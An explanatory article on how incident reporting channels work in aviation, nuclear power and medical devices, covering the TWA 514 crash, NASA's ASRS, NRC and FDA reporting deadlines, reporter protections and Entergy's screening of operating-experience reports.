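# Incident reporting channels in safety-critical industries: routing reports, avoiding single points of failure and qualifying reviewers

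## What an incident reporting channel does

An incident reporting channel carries reports of failures and near misses from the people who saw them to someone who can judge them and act on them. Nuclear plants, airlines and hospitals run such channels, and regulators run higher-level ones. Most reports are routine, such as a mislabelled valve, a badly placed sign or a dose that somebody corrected in time. The best-known channel, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), grew out of a crash in Virginia that a better channel might have prevented.

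### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Boeing 727 approached Washington's Dulles airport through cloud. Air traffic control cleared the crew for an approach to runway 12 when the aircraft was 44 nautical miles out, and set no altitude limit. The captain took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet, but his chart allowed that altitude only much nearer the runway and gave minimums of more than 3,000 feet further out. The aircraft hit Mount Weather, killing all 92 people on board, according to *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’*, a retrospective in the Flight Safety Foundation's journal, AeroSafety World.

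The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, issued its report in November 1975. It found that about six weeks before the crash, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach. Those pilots descended to 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles from the radio beacon, landed safely, then reread the chart and realised their mistake. The NTSB did not name their airline, but NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) identifies it as United. The crew reported the incident through an internal programme United had started that January, which let pilots report hazards without giving their names.

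United's warning about the near miss reached its own crews and, informally, one local office of the regulator, but no other airlines. According to the NTSB, United contacted the control tower at Dulles, which belonged to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control. United's representative believed afterward that controllers would in future issue the clearance about 30 miles out and watch flights on radar when they had time. United then showed the chart to several of its own pilots, who all read it correctly. It decided that the FAA needed no recommendation and sent a notice to its own crews.

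TWA hardly needed United to point out that such clearances were dangerous, though. In July 1970 it had written to the FAA about clearances that gave no altitude, and had called the situation potentially disastrous. The US Air Force had been raising a related question since 1967. The FAA promised a study, sent controllers a cautionary notice in December 1970 and cancelled the notice the following June. After the crash FAA witnesses testified that they had known of no potential misunderstanding. The board did not accept this, and it listed the FAA's failure to act in time among the contributing factors. (Two of the five board members dissented on the main cause. They blamed the controller and the pilot directly and saw no real confusion over terms.)

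There were therefore two different failures. United's warning never reached the crews who needed it, while TWA's warning reached the right agency but led to no lasting change. Sharing reports more widely would have addressed the first failure but done little to prevent the second.

The NTSB also found that the FAA had no formal system through which pilots or controllers could report unsafe flight procedures around airports. Witnesses said that people kept quiet because they feared punishment. The FAA opened its own reporting programme in May 1975 and promised limited protection from discipline, but pilots and controllers distrusted a programme run by the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA then asked NASA, which had no such power, to take over. ASRS began work on 15 April 1976. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues,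 1976) records 1,464 reports in its first three months. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives a total of more than 2.3 million by its fiftieth anniversary, including 8,846 in February 2026.

### The basic terms

The examples in this table are invented, apart from the two that describe how ASRS works.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An event that caused harm or broke a safety limit | An infusion pump delivers ten times the intended dose and the patient needs treatment |
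| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | A nurse notices the wrong setting before starting the pump |
| External report | A report from outside the organisation that must judge it | A hospital writes to the pump's manufacturer |
| Mandatory report | A report that a law or licence requires | A nuclear plant telephones its regulator after an emergency shutdown |
| Voluntary report | A report that its author chooses to make | A pilot writes to ASRS about a confusing clearance |
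| Confidential report | The receiver knows the author and hides the name from everyone else | An ASRS analyst telephones a pilot, then removes her name from the record |
| Anonymous report | Not even the receiver knows the author | A nurse leaves an unsigned note in a hospital's safety box |
| Reviewer | A person who screens or analyses reports; an analyst does the full analysis | A retired controller reads pilots' accounts of misread clearances |
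| Designee | A person named to receive or decide on reports for an organisation or its manager | A plant manager appoints an engineer to decide which outside reports need study |
| Single point of failure | One person, inbox or program whose absence or mistake stops a report, with nothing else to catch it | Only one employee reads the safety inbox, and he is on leave |

The table's categories can overlap. United's October descent went below a minimum altitude and hurt nobody, so it fits both of the first two rows. Each law sets its own boundaries between the categories. US aviation rules treat an accident as a separate class of event, and ASRS forwards accident reports to the investigators instead of keeping them.

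Mandatory reporting catches only the problems that rule-makers anticipated. In 1974 a crew that noticed a faulty navigation aid had to tell the nearest ground station, but crews had no such duty to report a clearance that pilots could misread, and that was the hazard that killed people. William Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, argued that mandatory systems may collect more reports but shallower ones, because the person filling in the form wonders who will use it and for what. Reynard directed ASRS, a voluntary system, from 1980 to 1996, so his preference is unsurprising. Voluntary reports, however, are not a representative sample of what happens, as NASA's *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* acknowledges. If one airport has ten reports and another has one, the pilots at the first may just be more willing to report.

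Reviewers often have questions, and a confidential report, unlike an anonymous one, lets them contact the reporter. Billings and colleagues found that more than 99% of the reports in ASRS's first quarter identified their author, and the staff went back to reporters in over 150 cases. Once an analyst has no more questions, ASRS returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, which makes the report anonymous.

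### Five stages, and one report

A report passes through intake, screening, analysis, action and feedback to the reporter. Organisations use different names for these steps and sometimes combine two of them, but a working channel has to do all five.

In an invented example, a first officer is taxiing at night at a regional airport. The sign for her turn stands beyond the junction, so she misses the turn and continues towards the runway. The captain brakes just short of the holding line. No other aircraft is near, nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. The flight leaves four minutes late.

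Her report enters the channel at intake, here a web form that she fills in at the hotel. The form's wording matters even at this stage, because if it asked only about injury and damage, she could reasonably conclude that what happened that evening did not count, and close the page.

The next morning, a reviewer screens the report to decide how urgent it is and who should look into it. An aircraft that strays onto a runway in use can cause a collision, so she marks the report urgent and passes it to an analyst who used to work in a control tower, rather than to the colleague who knows engines. If she judged it a trivial navigation error, she could file it, and it would go no further unless someone else also read it.

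The analyst telephones the first officer and learns that the sign was also unlit, a detail the form had no box for. He then searches the database and finds two older reports about the same junction, both of which looked minor when they arrived. That part of the story is realistic. Reynard wrote that his staff had given up trying to define a trivial report, because one that looked trivial alone could point to a real problem when compared with others.

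The analyst cannot move the sign himself because he does not own it, so he sends an alert, without the first officer's name, to the airport and the FAA. The airport's manager must then decide whether to move it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, with data to the end of 2023, notes that ASRS also has no authority to correct anything directly. In a real case from the briefing, similar to this invented one, ASRS sent a notice in 2023 about taxiway markings at Los Angeles, and the airport replied that it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge.

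In its first three months, from mid-April to mid-July 1976, ASRS sent out 130 alert bulletins, and Billings and colleagues counted 108 responses from the FAA and others. In 70 of these, the recipient had acted, was acting or intended to act. In 19 of those 70, the recipient had already started on the problem when the bulletin came, which leaves 51 where the alert could have made the difference. In another 27 of the 108 responses, the recipient found no problem in the system, or found the bulletin wrong or too thin to investigate. This is a respectable result for a three-month-old system whose contractor had only just begun processing reports. The responses do not show how many accidents the alerts prevented, and NASA accepts that nobody can know that number.

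Last, the channel tells the first officer what became of her report. She gets a receipt within days and, from a good channel, a note some months later saying that the airport has moved the sign. In Reynard's time, ASRS returned the identification strip with a date stamp, two blank forms, a letter of thanks and the current issue of its newsletter, and encouraged its analysts to add a short personal message. This was partly courtesy, but Reynard also expected most people to stop reporting if they saw nothing come of it.

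### Upward and sideways

Reports travel in two directions. They go upward from a plant, crew or ward to an independent body, which can compare many reports, or to a regulator, which can also order changes. They also go sideways to other plants, airlines or hospitals that use the same equipment or procedures and may soon have the same problem. In 1974, United's call to the Dulles tower was a weak upward report, and there was no sideways route to TWA.

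Even a company with a good internal reporting programme can fail to pass on what it learns. NASA calls such programmes closed systems and says their advantages include details that staff might never send to a national body and remedies that suit the company. But a company may be tempted to suppress a report that makes it look bad, and other companies can't learn from its reports unless it shares the data. When NASA wrote this, in about 2002, most US airline programmes of this type supported sharing their data with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

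Sharing reports between sites also makes work for the people who receive them. A plant that gets every other plant's reports has to decide which apply to its own pumps and procedures, usually with less information than the sender had.

In American nuclear power, reports of events go up to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. Information also moves sideways between plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which circulates "operating experience", the industry's term for information about events at one's own and other plants. The industry founded INPO after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which was preceded by an unanswered warning memo. In aviation, the FAA regulates the industry and pays for ASRS, while NASA runs ASRS and sends what it learns up to the FAA and out to pilots. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)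 regulates medicines and medical devices and takes reports about them from manufacturers, hospitals and the public. In England, the National Health Service (NHS) has a national system that collects reports of patient safety events from hospitals and other providers.

### Learning and accountability

People want incident reports to provide accountability and learning. Accountability means establishing who broke which rule and what penalty, repair or compensation should follow. Learning means finding out why a competent person did the wrong thing and who is likely to do it next.

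Accountability and learning are both legitimate purposes for a channel, but they require different designs. Accountability needs names, preserved evidence and complete coverage, so that a regulator can treat an absence of reports from a plant as a sign that nothing happened there. Learning needs candour, above all from the person who made the mistake and has the most to lose by describing it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) destroys its original reports once analysts have finished with them, which is reasonable for a research programme but would be unacceptable for a prosecutor, who has to preserve evidence.

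The history of ASRS supports separating the body that collects reports from the one that punishes people. The FAA's 1975 programme promised reporters protection, but they distrusted it because the FAA also punished people. When NASA ran the reporting system, people admitted mistakes. Reynard reported that human errors, often confessed, appeared in more than 70% of the roughly 297,000 reports ASRS had received by then. He gave no matching figure for the FAA's short-lived programme, so the size of the effect is unknown, but what witnesses at the TWA hearing had said about fear makes it plausible that the separation made people more willing to admit errors.

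Separation limits a reporting channel's power to get problems fixed. In *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, Linda Connell explained that ASRS neither monitors nor demands corrective action, because any appearance of taking sides could make people less willing to report. ASRS can send the FAA a warning like TWA's 1970 letter, but it cannot make the FAA act on it.

The designers of ASRS chose a compromise in which reports of crimes and accidents lose their protection and go to the authorities with names attached. For most other reports, the FAA limits the penalties it will impose. Critics could fear that offenders would file reports to avoid punishment. Billings and colleagues recorded that in the first three months the FAA checked 169 times whether a report on file might spare someone a penalty, and found such a report 16 times.

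## Setting up the intake: who reports, to whom, how fast and with what protection

The people who set up a channel must first decide who will receive the reports, because that limits most of their other choices. A regulator can compel companies to report, but a body without legal powers has to persuade people to do so, usually by protecting them from punishment.

### Choosing the receiver

A regulator's main advantage is that it can act on the reports it receives. When a reactor's emergency cooling starts unexpectedly, the NRC can question the operators, send inspectors and, if necessary, order the plant to stay shut down. The NRC gives two reasons for immediate reporting: it may have to act at once to protect the public, or it may need accurate information because the public is already worried.

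The drawback is that people are afraid to report to a regulator, as the FAA found in 1975. This is less of a problem for the NRC because most of its event reports come from companies rather than from individuals describing their own mistakes. A company that conceals an event risks its licence, and the NRC's resident inspectors at the plants may notice what nobody reported. A pilot who misreads a chart and corrects herself in time usually leaves nothing for an inspector to find. Reporting to a regulator therefore works well for events that an inspector could discover anyway, but poorly for private mistakes.

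NASA collects confidential reports of aviation mistakes. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to renew permission to collect the reports, explains that the FAA chose NASA as an independent third party because the public trusted it. People who report to NASA bypass both their employer and the agency that could penalise them. NASA does the same job for the Federal Railroad Administration through the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), a sister system for railway staff.

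NASA invited public comments on the renewal and received 640, which it describes as overwhelmingly supportive. People who comment on a reporting system mostly like it already, so this is weak evidence of what everyone else thinks. NASA expects about 126,000 ASRS reports a year. Airlines forward 107,100 of them electronically from their internal programmes, and about 18,900, or 15%, come to NASA directly. Most reporters have therefore already told their employer something. The independent receiver matters most to the others, and NASA says many of them have no other confidential and non-punitive place to report. Private pilots and people at small companies are obvious examples.

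An independent receiver also costs money, and much of the cost is fixed. NASA puts the contract for processing reports at about $3 million a year for each of its two systems. That is roughly $24 per ASRS report but $750 per railway report, because C3RS is expected to receive only 4,000 a year. The comparison is crude, since many ASRS reports get only a first screening. Still, a small industry that sets up its own independent receiver should expect to pay a lot per report.

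The third model is an industry body, INPO. The companies that run US nuclear plants fund it, and its engineers know the equipment well enough to discuss a failed pump in detail. Members share operating experience through INPO and keep it confidential. They have a strong reason to take part, because a serious accident at one plant would damage all of them, as Three Mile Island did. But outsiders can't easily check whether INPO handled a report well, and INPO can't revoke a licence, so it has to rely on pressure from other members.

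American nuclear plants report to both the regulator and the industry body. A new channel could divide the work similarly and add a third party to receive reports from individuals. If it can have only one receiver, the choice depends on whose reports are missing. When companies are hiding serious events, the receiver needs legal powers, but pilots or nurses who keep quiet about their own errors are more likely to report to somebody who cannot punish them.

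### What people must report

A legal duty to report works only if people can tell when it applies and someone can detect a breach. All three industries therefore require reports of events above some threshold of seriousness and invite reports of less serious ones.

Mandatory reporting often covers events that caused no harm. Nuclear operators must report a condition that could have prevented a safety system from working, even if the system wasn't needed at the time, but they need not report the failure of one component if a backup in the same system was working. Medical device manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries, and also about malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. In European aviation, Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, engineers and others to report occurrences that may represent a significant risk to safety,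 and a separate regulation lists them. US aviation rules are narrower, requiring aircraft operators to notify the NTSB immediately of accidents and a short list of serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. ASRS collects much of the rest through voluntary reports.

The duty to report can also depend on who saw the event. Under the FDA's device rules, 21 CFR Part 803, hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but not malfunctions that hurt nobody. If a nurse notices a pump delivering the wrong dose and stops it before it harms the patient, the hospital has no federal duty to report it. The nurse or the hospital may still report it voluntarily through MedWatch, the FDA's programme for reports from clinicians and the public. If neither does, the FDA depends on the manufacturer hearing about the fault, which may never happen.

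Setting the threshold too low also causes problems. In 1980, the year after Three Mile Island, the NRC told plants to report 12 types of significant event within one hour. NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* describes how the agency revised the list in 1983, 1992 and 2000, dropping several categories and giving plants more time to report less urgent events. In August 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to abolish all immediate notices for non-emergency events, according to the NRC's account of the petition. NRC staff instead recommended dropping six of these notices, clarifying the guidance on two and keeping the rest.

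The NRC estimates that, before discounting, dropping the six notices would save the industry about $4.0 million in operating costs and the NRC itself about $5.1 million. The NRC would save more because its staff have to take each call, assess it and pass it on. After start-up costs and discounting at 7% a year, the overall net benefit would be about $3.7 million, with a 90% range of $1.6 million to $6.1 million. This is a small sum for the nuclear industry, so the case for the change rests mainly on whether the six notices are useful. The NRC argues that they concern events that are unimportant to safety, need no prompt response or reach the agency by another route. Some state and local governments would face costs because they rely on notices that plants would no longer have to make.

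A new channel has no record of which reports will prove useful, so it makes sense to start with a broad list of reportable events and publish a date for shortening it. The NRC shortened its list after three years and has been arguing about the remaining items since.

### How fast

An early report lets the receiver help, but its author may not yet know what happened. For many events, the NRC therefore requires both a telephone call within hours and a written report within weeks.

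The rule on telephone calls is 10 CFR 50.72, which appears online as eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. As the rule stood on 9 July 2026, a plant must call within these limits:

- **Declared emergency:** immediately after telling state or local agencies, and no more than one hour after the declaration. For all but the lowest emergency class, the plant must also start sending the NRC live reactor data within that hour.
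- **One hour:** a departure from the plant's technical specifications (the operating limits in its licence) that the rules allow only in an emergency.
- **Four hours:** a shutdown that the technical specifications require; an event in which emergency cooling water entered the reactor system, or should have, in response to a valid signal; an unplanned activation of the reactor protection system while the reactor was critical, meaning that it was sustaining a chain reaction; or an event related to health, safety or the environment for which the plant plans a news release or notifies another government agency.
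- **Eight hours:** serious degradation of the plant or its safety barriers; a condition that nobody had analysed and that significantly reduces safety; the valid activation of certain safety systems; a condition that could have prevented a safety function; the transport of a radioactively contaminated person to an outside medical facility; or a major loss of emergency assessment or communications.

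These are outer limits, and the plant must call sooner if it practically can. The duty covers events up to three years old when the plant discovers them. The parallel rules for new reactors, Part 53 in the eCFR, use the same one-, four- and eight-hour classes.

The news-release item is unusual because it depends on publicity as well as danger. It follows from the NRC's second purpose for immediate reports, since an agency that first hears of a plant's problem from a journalist cannot reassure the public.

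Under 10 CFR 50.73, the plant must send a written licensee event report within 60 days of discovering an event on the regulation's list, which overlaps with the telephone list. The report must describe what happened, why, what the consequences were or could have been, what the plant is doing about it and whether similar events happened there before, and it must name someone who can answer questions. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) raised the limit from 30 days to 60 and also aimed to cut reports of events with little safety significance.

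These rules may soon change. The eCFR lists no amendments to 50.72 after March 2023, but the NRC has merged the plan to drop some notices into a much wider revision of its reactor rules. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported on 11 September that the NRC had issued the wider proposal, which would update the requirements for nonemergency events and reduce routine reporting. The public has 30 days to comment after formal publication. *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (NRC, 2026), a February schedule, listed 7 May for the proposal and 23 November for the final rule. The proposal came out about four months late, so the November date looks optimistic. Until a final rule takes effect, plants must keep to the limits above.

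European aviation also separates the first notice from the explanation. Regulation 376/2014 gives an individual 72 hours after becoming aware of an occurrence to report it, unless exceptional circumstances prevent this. The individual usually reports to an employer, which then has another 72 hours to inform the national authority, so the authority may not hear of the occurrence for six days. An employer whose analysis finds an actual or potential safety risk must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days of the original report and final results, in principle, within three months.

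Delays can be longer for medical devices. Part 803 gives a hospital 10 working days to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer. The hospital reports a serious injury only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who the manufacturer is. The manufacturer then has 30 calendar days to report to the FDA. If both use all their time, the FDA learns of the injury about six weeks after the hospital did. The manufacturer has only five working days when it must take remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, or when the FDA has asked in writing for faster reports.

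A deadline also needs a starting point, and a badly chosen one lets an organisation delay the deadline by leaving its mail unread. The FDA's rule largely prevents this. For ordinary 30-day reports, a manufacturer is considered aware of an event as soon as any of its employees is, so the 30 days begin when a sales representative receives a complaint, even if he never forwards it to the safety department. This is a good rule to copy, but it works only if the company trains its sales staff to recognise reportable complaints.

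Voluntary systems can encourage prompt reporting even though they cannot impose a deadline. ASRS accepts reports at any time, but a reporter who wants protection from FAA penalties must file within 10 days.

### How much protection to offer

ASRS gives reporters two legal protections that people often confuse. First, 14 CFR 91.25 bars the FAA from using a report to NASA, or anything derived from it, as evidence in an enforcement case, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. People can therefore safely report their own violations. Second, if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, for example from radar, it waives certain penalties if the pilot can prove that she had reported it. This gives people a reason to report events that the FAA might discover anyway.

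NASA's briefing reproduces the conditions for the waiver from the FAA's advisory circular 00-46F. All four must hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or conduct that shows a lack of qualification or competence.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation of aviation law in an enforcement action during the previous five years.
4. The person proves that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

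ASRS returns a date-stamped strip to the reporter as proof of filing. Once a pilot has her strip, it is the only evidence that she reported. NASA relies on two exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act to refuse requests for identifying details.

The waiver covers only a fine or the suspension of the pilot's licence, so it is narrower than the popular term "immunity" suggests. The FAA can still record that she broke the rules, and the circular does not promise to waive revocation. The waiver also doesn't stop an airline from disciplining her or a passenger from suing. The railway system offers more protection against employer discipline, because the carriers sign agreements that protect their employees from it.

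Critics can object that this protects careless people. Suppose a pilot wanders into restricted airspace because he didn't check his chart. He files a report that evening, and when the FAA identifies him from the radar record, he produces his strip and keeps his licence. Another pilot who made the same mistake but had never heard of ASRS might lose hers for a month. That seems unfair, and the public might reasonably prefer that both face a penalty.

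The waiver covers only inadvertent violations, which excludes a good deal of carelessness. In *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), a federal appeals court considered the case of an airline crew that had landed at the wrong airport in Wyoming. The court distinguished someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee from someone who leaves the cup on the edge of a table. The second person didn't mean to spill it either, but he chose to take the risk, so the spill was not inadvertent. Repeated use is also limited, because the FAA can still make a finding of violation when it waives a penalty, and that finding disqualifies the pilot from another waiver for five years.

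The FAA waives a penalty only when it already knows about the violation, and in return NASA receives many reports of events that nobody else would have known about. During the system's first three months, the FAA found a report on file in 16 cases, equal to about 1% of the reports received. If that ratio is typical, the FAA waives few penalties relative to the number of reports NASA receives. But the figure comes from a new programme fifty years ago, and pilots today may be much more likely to file simply to protect themselves.

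Removing names has a drawback whatever the ratio, because nobody at ASRS can later notice that the same pilot has reported the same error ten times. A channel could avoid this by keeping names in a sealed index, but reporters would then have to trust whoever could open it. For aviation the existing compromise seems right, because airlines have other ways to find weak pilots, including regular simulator checks. An industry without such checks would have a harder choice.

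The European rule, Regulation 376/2014, protects reporters more broadly, with no 10-day limit or five-year condition. Governments must not bring proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent breach that they know about only because someone reported it, although national criminal law still applies. Employers may not punish staff on the basis of their reports. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct, or a serious and obvious disregard of risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility.

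Mandatory systems offer much less protection, since they don't depend on people's willingness to report. The NRC publishes nuclear operators' event reports and can still penalize an operator for a violation it reported. The law does forbid operators from retaliating against employees who raise safety concerns with the NRC. Device reports to the FDA do not count as an admission that the device caused the harm, and a federal statute keeps hospitals' reports out of private lawsuits unless the author knew they were false. That removes one reason for a hospital's lawyers to delay a report.

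### The door

Nuclear plants report by phone to NRC officers, who are on duty day and night at the agency's Headquarters Operations Center. The calls go over a dedicated telephone network, the Emergency Notification System. If it fails, federal regulations (eCFR) require the plant to use an ordinary telephone or any other method that gets the report through as soon as practical. Plants must also report a major loss of communications within eight hours, so the NRC should learn of such a failure soon.

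The caller works from a standard worksheet, Form 361, whose fields include the reactor's power before and after the event and whether anything was unusual or not understood. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* (2026), the NRC was renewing its event forms in April 2026 without changing how licensees use them. The duty officer can ask further questions and, if the event is still developing, require the plant to keep the line open. While the event lasts, the plant must call again as soon as conditions worsen and pass on the results of its assessments and any "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". This last requirement is valuable because people under pressure tend to report only what they can explain.

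Staffing a desk around the clock is expensive because covering all 168 hours in a week takes more than four full-time people, even before allowing for illness and holidays. The expense makes sense if the receiver would act on a report during the night. ASRS has little use for a night shift because it screens reports within five working days and could not fix a hazard such as a badly placed taxiway sign overnight.

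A web form suits that pace. Of the ASRS reports that come directly to NASA, about 18,660 a year arrive through the website and 240 on paper. NASA keeps the paper form to avoid excluding anyone. It also has separate forms for jobs such as air traffic control, maintenance, cabin crew and drone operations, so that a mechanic doesn't have to answer questions about altitude. Some commenters in 2025 asked for a mobile app, dictation and questions that adapt to earlier answers. One warned that automated processing without guaranteed anonymity would harm safety. NASA replied that it was considering a mobile form and better processing if it had the money.

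Small organisations often choose a shared inbox or a named contact instead, because either takes five minutes to set up. A named contact can reassure a nervous reporter, who knows who will read the message. But that person will eventually take leave or change jobs, and senders may keep using the old address for years. In a shared inbox, each person can assume that a colleague has answered a message. If an organisation must use email, it should publish an address that belongs to a role, record every message in a log and name the person on duty each day. It also needs a telephone number for anything that might be urgent.

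Having several reporting channels helps reporters, provided that all of them feed the same log. ASRS takes reports by web, post and transfer from airlines, stamps each with its date of receipt and later combines reports of the same event into one record. The NRC's backup telephone lines likewise lead to the same operations centre. If each channel has its own owner and its own list, two offices may each see only part of a pattern, or a sender may pick the wrong office and hear nothing. Whoever receives a misdirected report should have to forward it and tell the sender, since senders cannot be expected to know which office handles what.

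Every reporting channel should also send an acknowledgement. A caller to the NRC knows that an officer heard the report, but someone who submits a web form does not know whether anyone has it. The receipt should give a reference number, the date, a way to add information and how long to wait before following up if nothing more arrives. It should also state accurately what has happened to the report so far, because an automatic reply from an inbox shows only that the mail server was working. The FDA's electronic system sends device manufacturers a series of acknowledgements, the last of which confirms whether the report loaded into the device database.

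| System | Receiver | Duty | Deadline | Protection | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC telephone notice (10 CFR 50.72) | Regulator | Mandatory for listed events | One, four or eight hours; one hour after declaring an emergency | No waiver for the operator; ban on retaliation against employees | Operations centre, staffed day and night, with backup lines |
| NRC written report (10 CFR 50.73) | Regulator | Mandatory for listed events | 60 days from discovery | As above | Written report naming a contact at the plant |
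| INPO | Industry body | Exchange among member companies | No deadline in law | Confidential among members | Members' private network |
| ASRS | NASA, for the FAA | Voluntary | None; 10 days to qualify for the waiver | Name removed; FAA barred from using the report; waiver of some penalties | Web form, post or transfer from an airline |
| EU aviation (Regulation 376/2014) | Usually the employer, then the national authority | Mandatory for listed occurrences, voluntary below | 72 hours for the individual, then 72 hours for the organisation | Limits on prosecution and employer discipline, except for grave misconduct | Employer's reporting system or the authority's |
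| FDA, device manufacturers (21 CFR Part 803) | Regulator | Mandatory for deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | 30 calendar days; five working days in urgent cases | Report is not an admission | Electronic submission |
| FDA, hospitals (21 CFR Part 803) | FDA and manufacturer for deaths; usually the manufacturer alone for serious injuries | Mandatory for both; voluntary for malfunctions | 10 working days | Not an admission; generally barred from private lawsuits | Electronic or paper form |

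## Getting each report to the right analyst

Nuclear plants screen reports about other plants as well as their own, and some have written detailed rules for doing it.

### Another plant's event

Suppose sea grass clogs the cooling-water intake of a coastal nuclear plant, and the operators have to shut down the reactor. The route this hypothetical report takes is based on real procedures. The plant describes what happened on Nuclear Network, INPO's computer network for the industry. INPO's staff screen events from plants around the world, classify some as noteworthy or significant, and publish those in a daily download.

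Entergy's *Operating Experience Program* (2005 and 2011 editions) describes what staff at the company's fleet of US nuclear plants were supposed to do with the download. Both editions are on file with the NRC. They don't show whether staff followed the procedure, and other companies' rules may differ.

Under the 2011 edition, an administrator downloads the new items, loads them into a database and prepares a list. About five operating experience coordinators read the items and then discuss them on a conference call between the sites. They give each item one of three codes:

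- **A, evaluation required:** the item shows a problem at an Entergy plant, or might do.
- **B, useful for site awareness:** the item has little or no chance of affecting the plant, but some of the staff should know about it.
- **C, not applicable.**

The coordinators look for similar equipment, including spares in the warehouse, and for similar designs, working practices and natural conditions. Entergy's examples of natural conditions include sea grass, so this report should get an A if the company has a plant on the coast. The coordinators record a code even for items they reject, so somebody can trace the decision later.

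Each site's Condition Review Group, a panel of managers who classify the plant's own problems and assign people to deal with them, then reviews the results. It can raise a B to an A. Items that remain at B go to a named contact in the relevant department, who acknowledges them weekly and can also ask for a fuller review. A report that the coordinators underrate therefore has two more chances to be corrected, but one they wrongly reject may have fewer, because the only correction Entergy describes is from B to A.

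### From screening to a condition report

The next step for an A item depends on how sure the coordinators are. If the item shows that an Entergy plant has a problem, staff open a condition report, an entry in the plant's corrective action system that commits the plant to investigating and fixing the problem. In 2005, the test was whether the event had a high probability of occurring at the plant and a high potential for bad consequences.

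If the coordinators only suspect a problem, somebody evaluates the item first. Entergy called this an impact evaluation in 2005 and a written review in 2011. An evaluator who finds an adverse condition must open a condition report immediately, even if the evaluation isn't finished.

The usual limit for an evaluation was 90 days. In 2005 Entergy also had a "fast track" of 30 days and a "red flag" that typically required an answer within two working days. Only the operating experience manager could extend an evaluation beyond 90 days. By 2011 the company used red flags for serious events at its own plants and gave the other sites up to two weeks to respond.

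INPO also publishes its own analyses of important events and trends. After November 2010 it graded them from 1 to 4, and Entergy handled each one largely according to its grade.

| INPO level | Contents | Entergy's response in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommendations based on significant events, an important industry issue or an adverse trend | Condition report at each site, with a board of senior managers to review the response |
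| 2 | A significant event or trend whose lessons each plant must check against its own situation | Condition report at each site |
| 3 | Early warning of an event that is or may be significant, possibly with details missing | Written review |
| 4 | Trends that INPO found in several years of reports | Written review |

Entergy used to open condition reports for Level 3 warnings too. It moved them to written reviews in the 2011 edition, after feedback from INPO. This presumably saved work, but it took the warnings out of the system with the strictest controls. As a partial substitute, the managers' panel looked at a list of overdue Level 3 and 4 reviews about once a month.

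A written review has four parts. In the sea grass case, the evaluator would first describe the hazard in his own words, without mentioning his plant, by explaining that debris can block the intake and the reactor then loses cooling water. He would then judge whether his plant is susceptible based on its design, not its good record so far. Next he would list the barriers that protect it, such as moving screens, an alarm and a procedure for reducing power. Finally, he would list any actions needed. If he relies on the procedure, he should check whether the operators know about it, because Entergy does not count a barrier as robust when its users are unaware of it.

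Much of this guidance is meant to keep evaluators from explaining a report away. Entergy told them to start by assuming that "this event can happen here," to look for similarities before differences, and not to dismiss an INPO report automatically because the other plant had a different design. The 2005 edition was more lenient and let coordinators code a report as not applicable because it came from a different type of reactor or identified no cause. Rejecting reports that identify no cause is risky, since the earliest warnings are often about failures that nobody yet understands.

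The NRC's information notices, which warn plants about possible hazards but require no reply, follow a similar route. If a notice clearly applies, the site opens a condition report. If it may apply, someone writes a review. If it clearly doesn't apply, a member of the screening team still has to document why.

Entergy handled reports of defective safety equipment more quickly. Manufacturers and plants must send these reports to the NRC under a regulation called Part 21. If a Part 21 report named an Entergy site, the site's coordinator had five days after the managers' screening to make sure someone had opened a condition report. Sites not named in the Part 21 report had 60 days to evaluate it.

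### Who may close it

A designee could close an ordinary evaluation without anyone else's agreement. Both editions give the final review to the operating experience manager "or designee", and Entergy's 2005 edition sets no qualification for the designee and requires no second signature. A departmental contact checked closed evaluations only on request. Normally the evaluator and the person who closes the evaluation would be different people, which gives some protection. In 2011 the manager or designee also had to compare the site's answer with those of other sites. This is useful because plants with the same pump should not reach opposite conclusions without a reason.

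Level 1 reports had a much stricter process. A site manager or director approved the response within 73 days of INPO issuing the report and presented it to the board of senior managers by day 75. The company had to define its corrective actions by day 90 and tell INPO how it would carry them out by day 150. INPO then reviewed the plans and normally examined the work in detail during plant visits. About a year after the board's approval, the plant had to check whether the actions had worked.

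The site's vice president or the plant's general manager had to attend the board. They could delegate this only during an extended absence of, say, a month. Entergy traced the rule to an INPO report about senior managers who were disengaged or relied too heavily on process. The company accepted a possible delay to secure a senior manager's attention. That seems right for a handful of very important reports, but it would stall a channel that applied the rule to every report.

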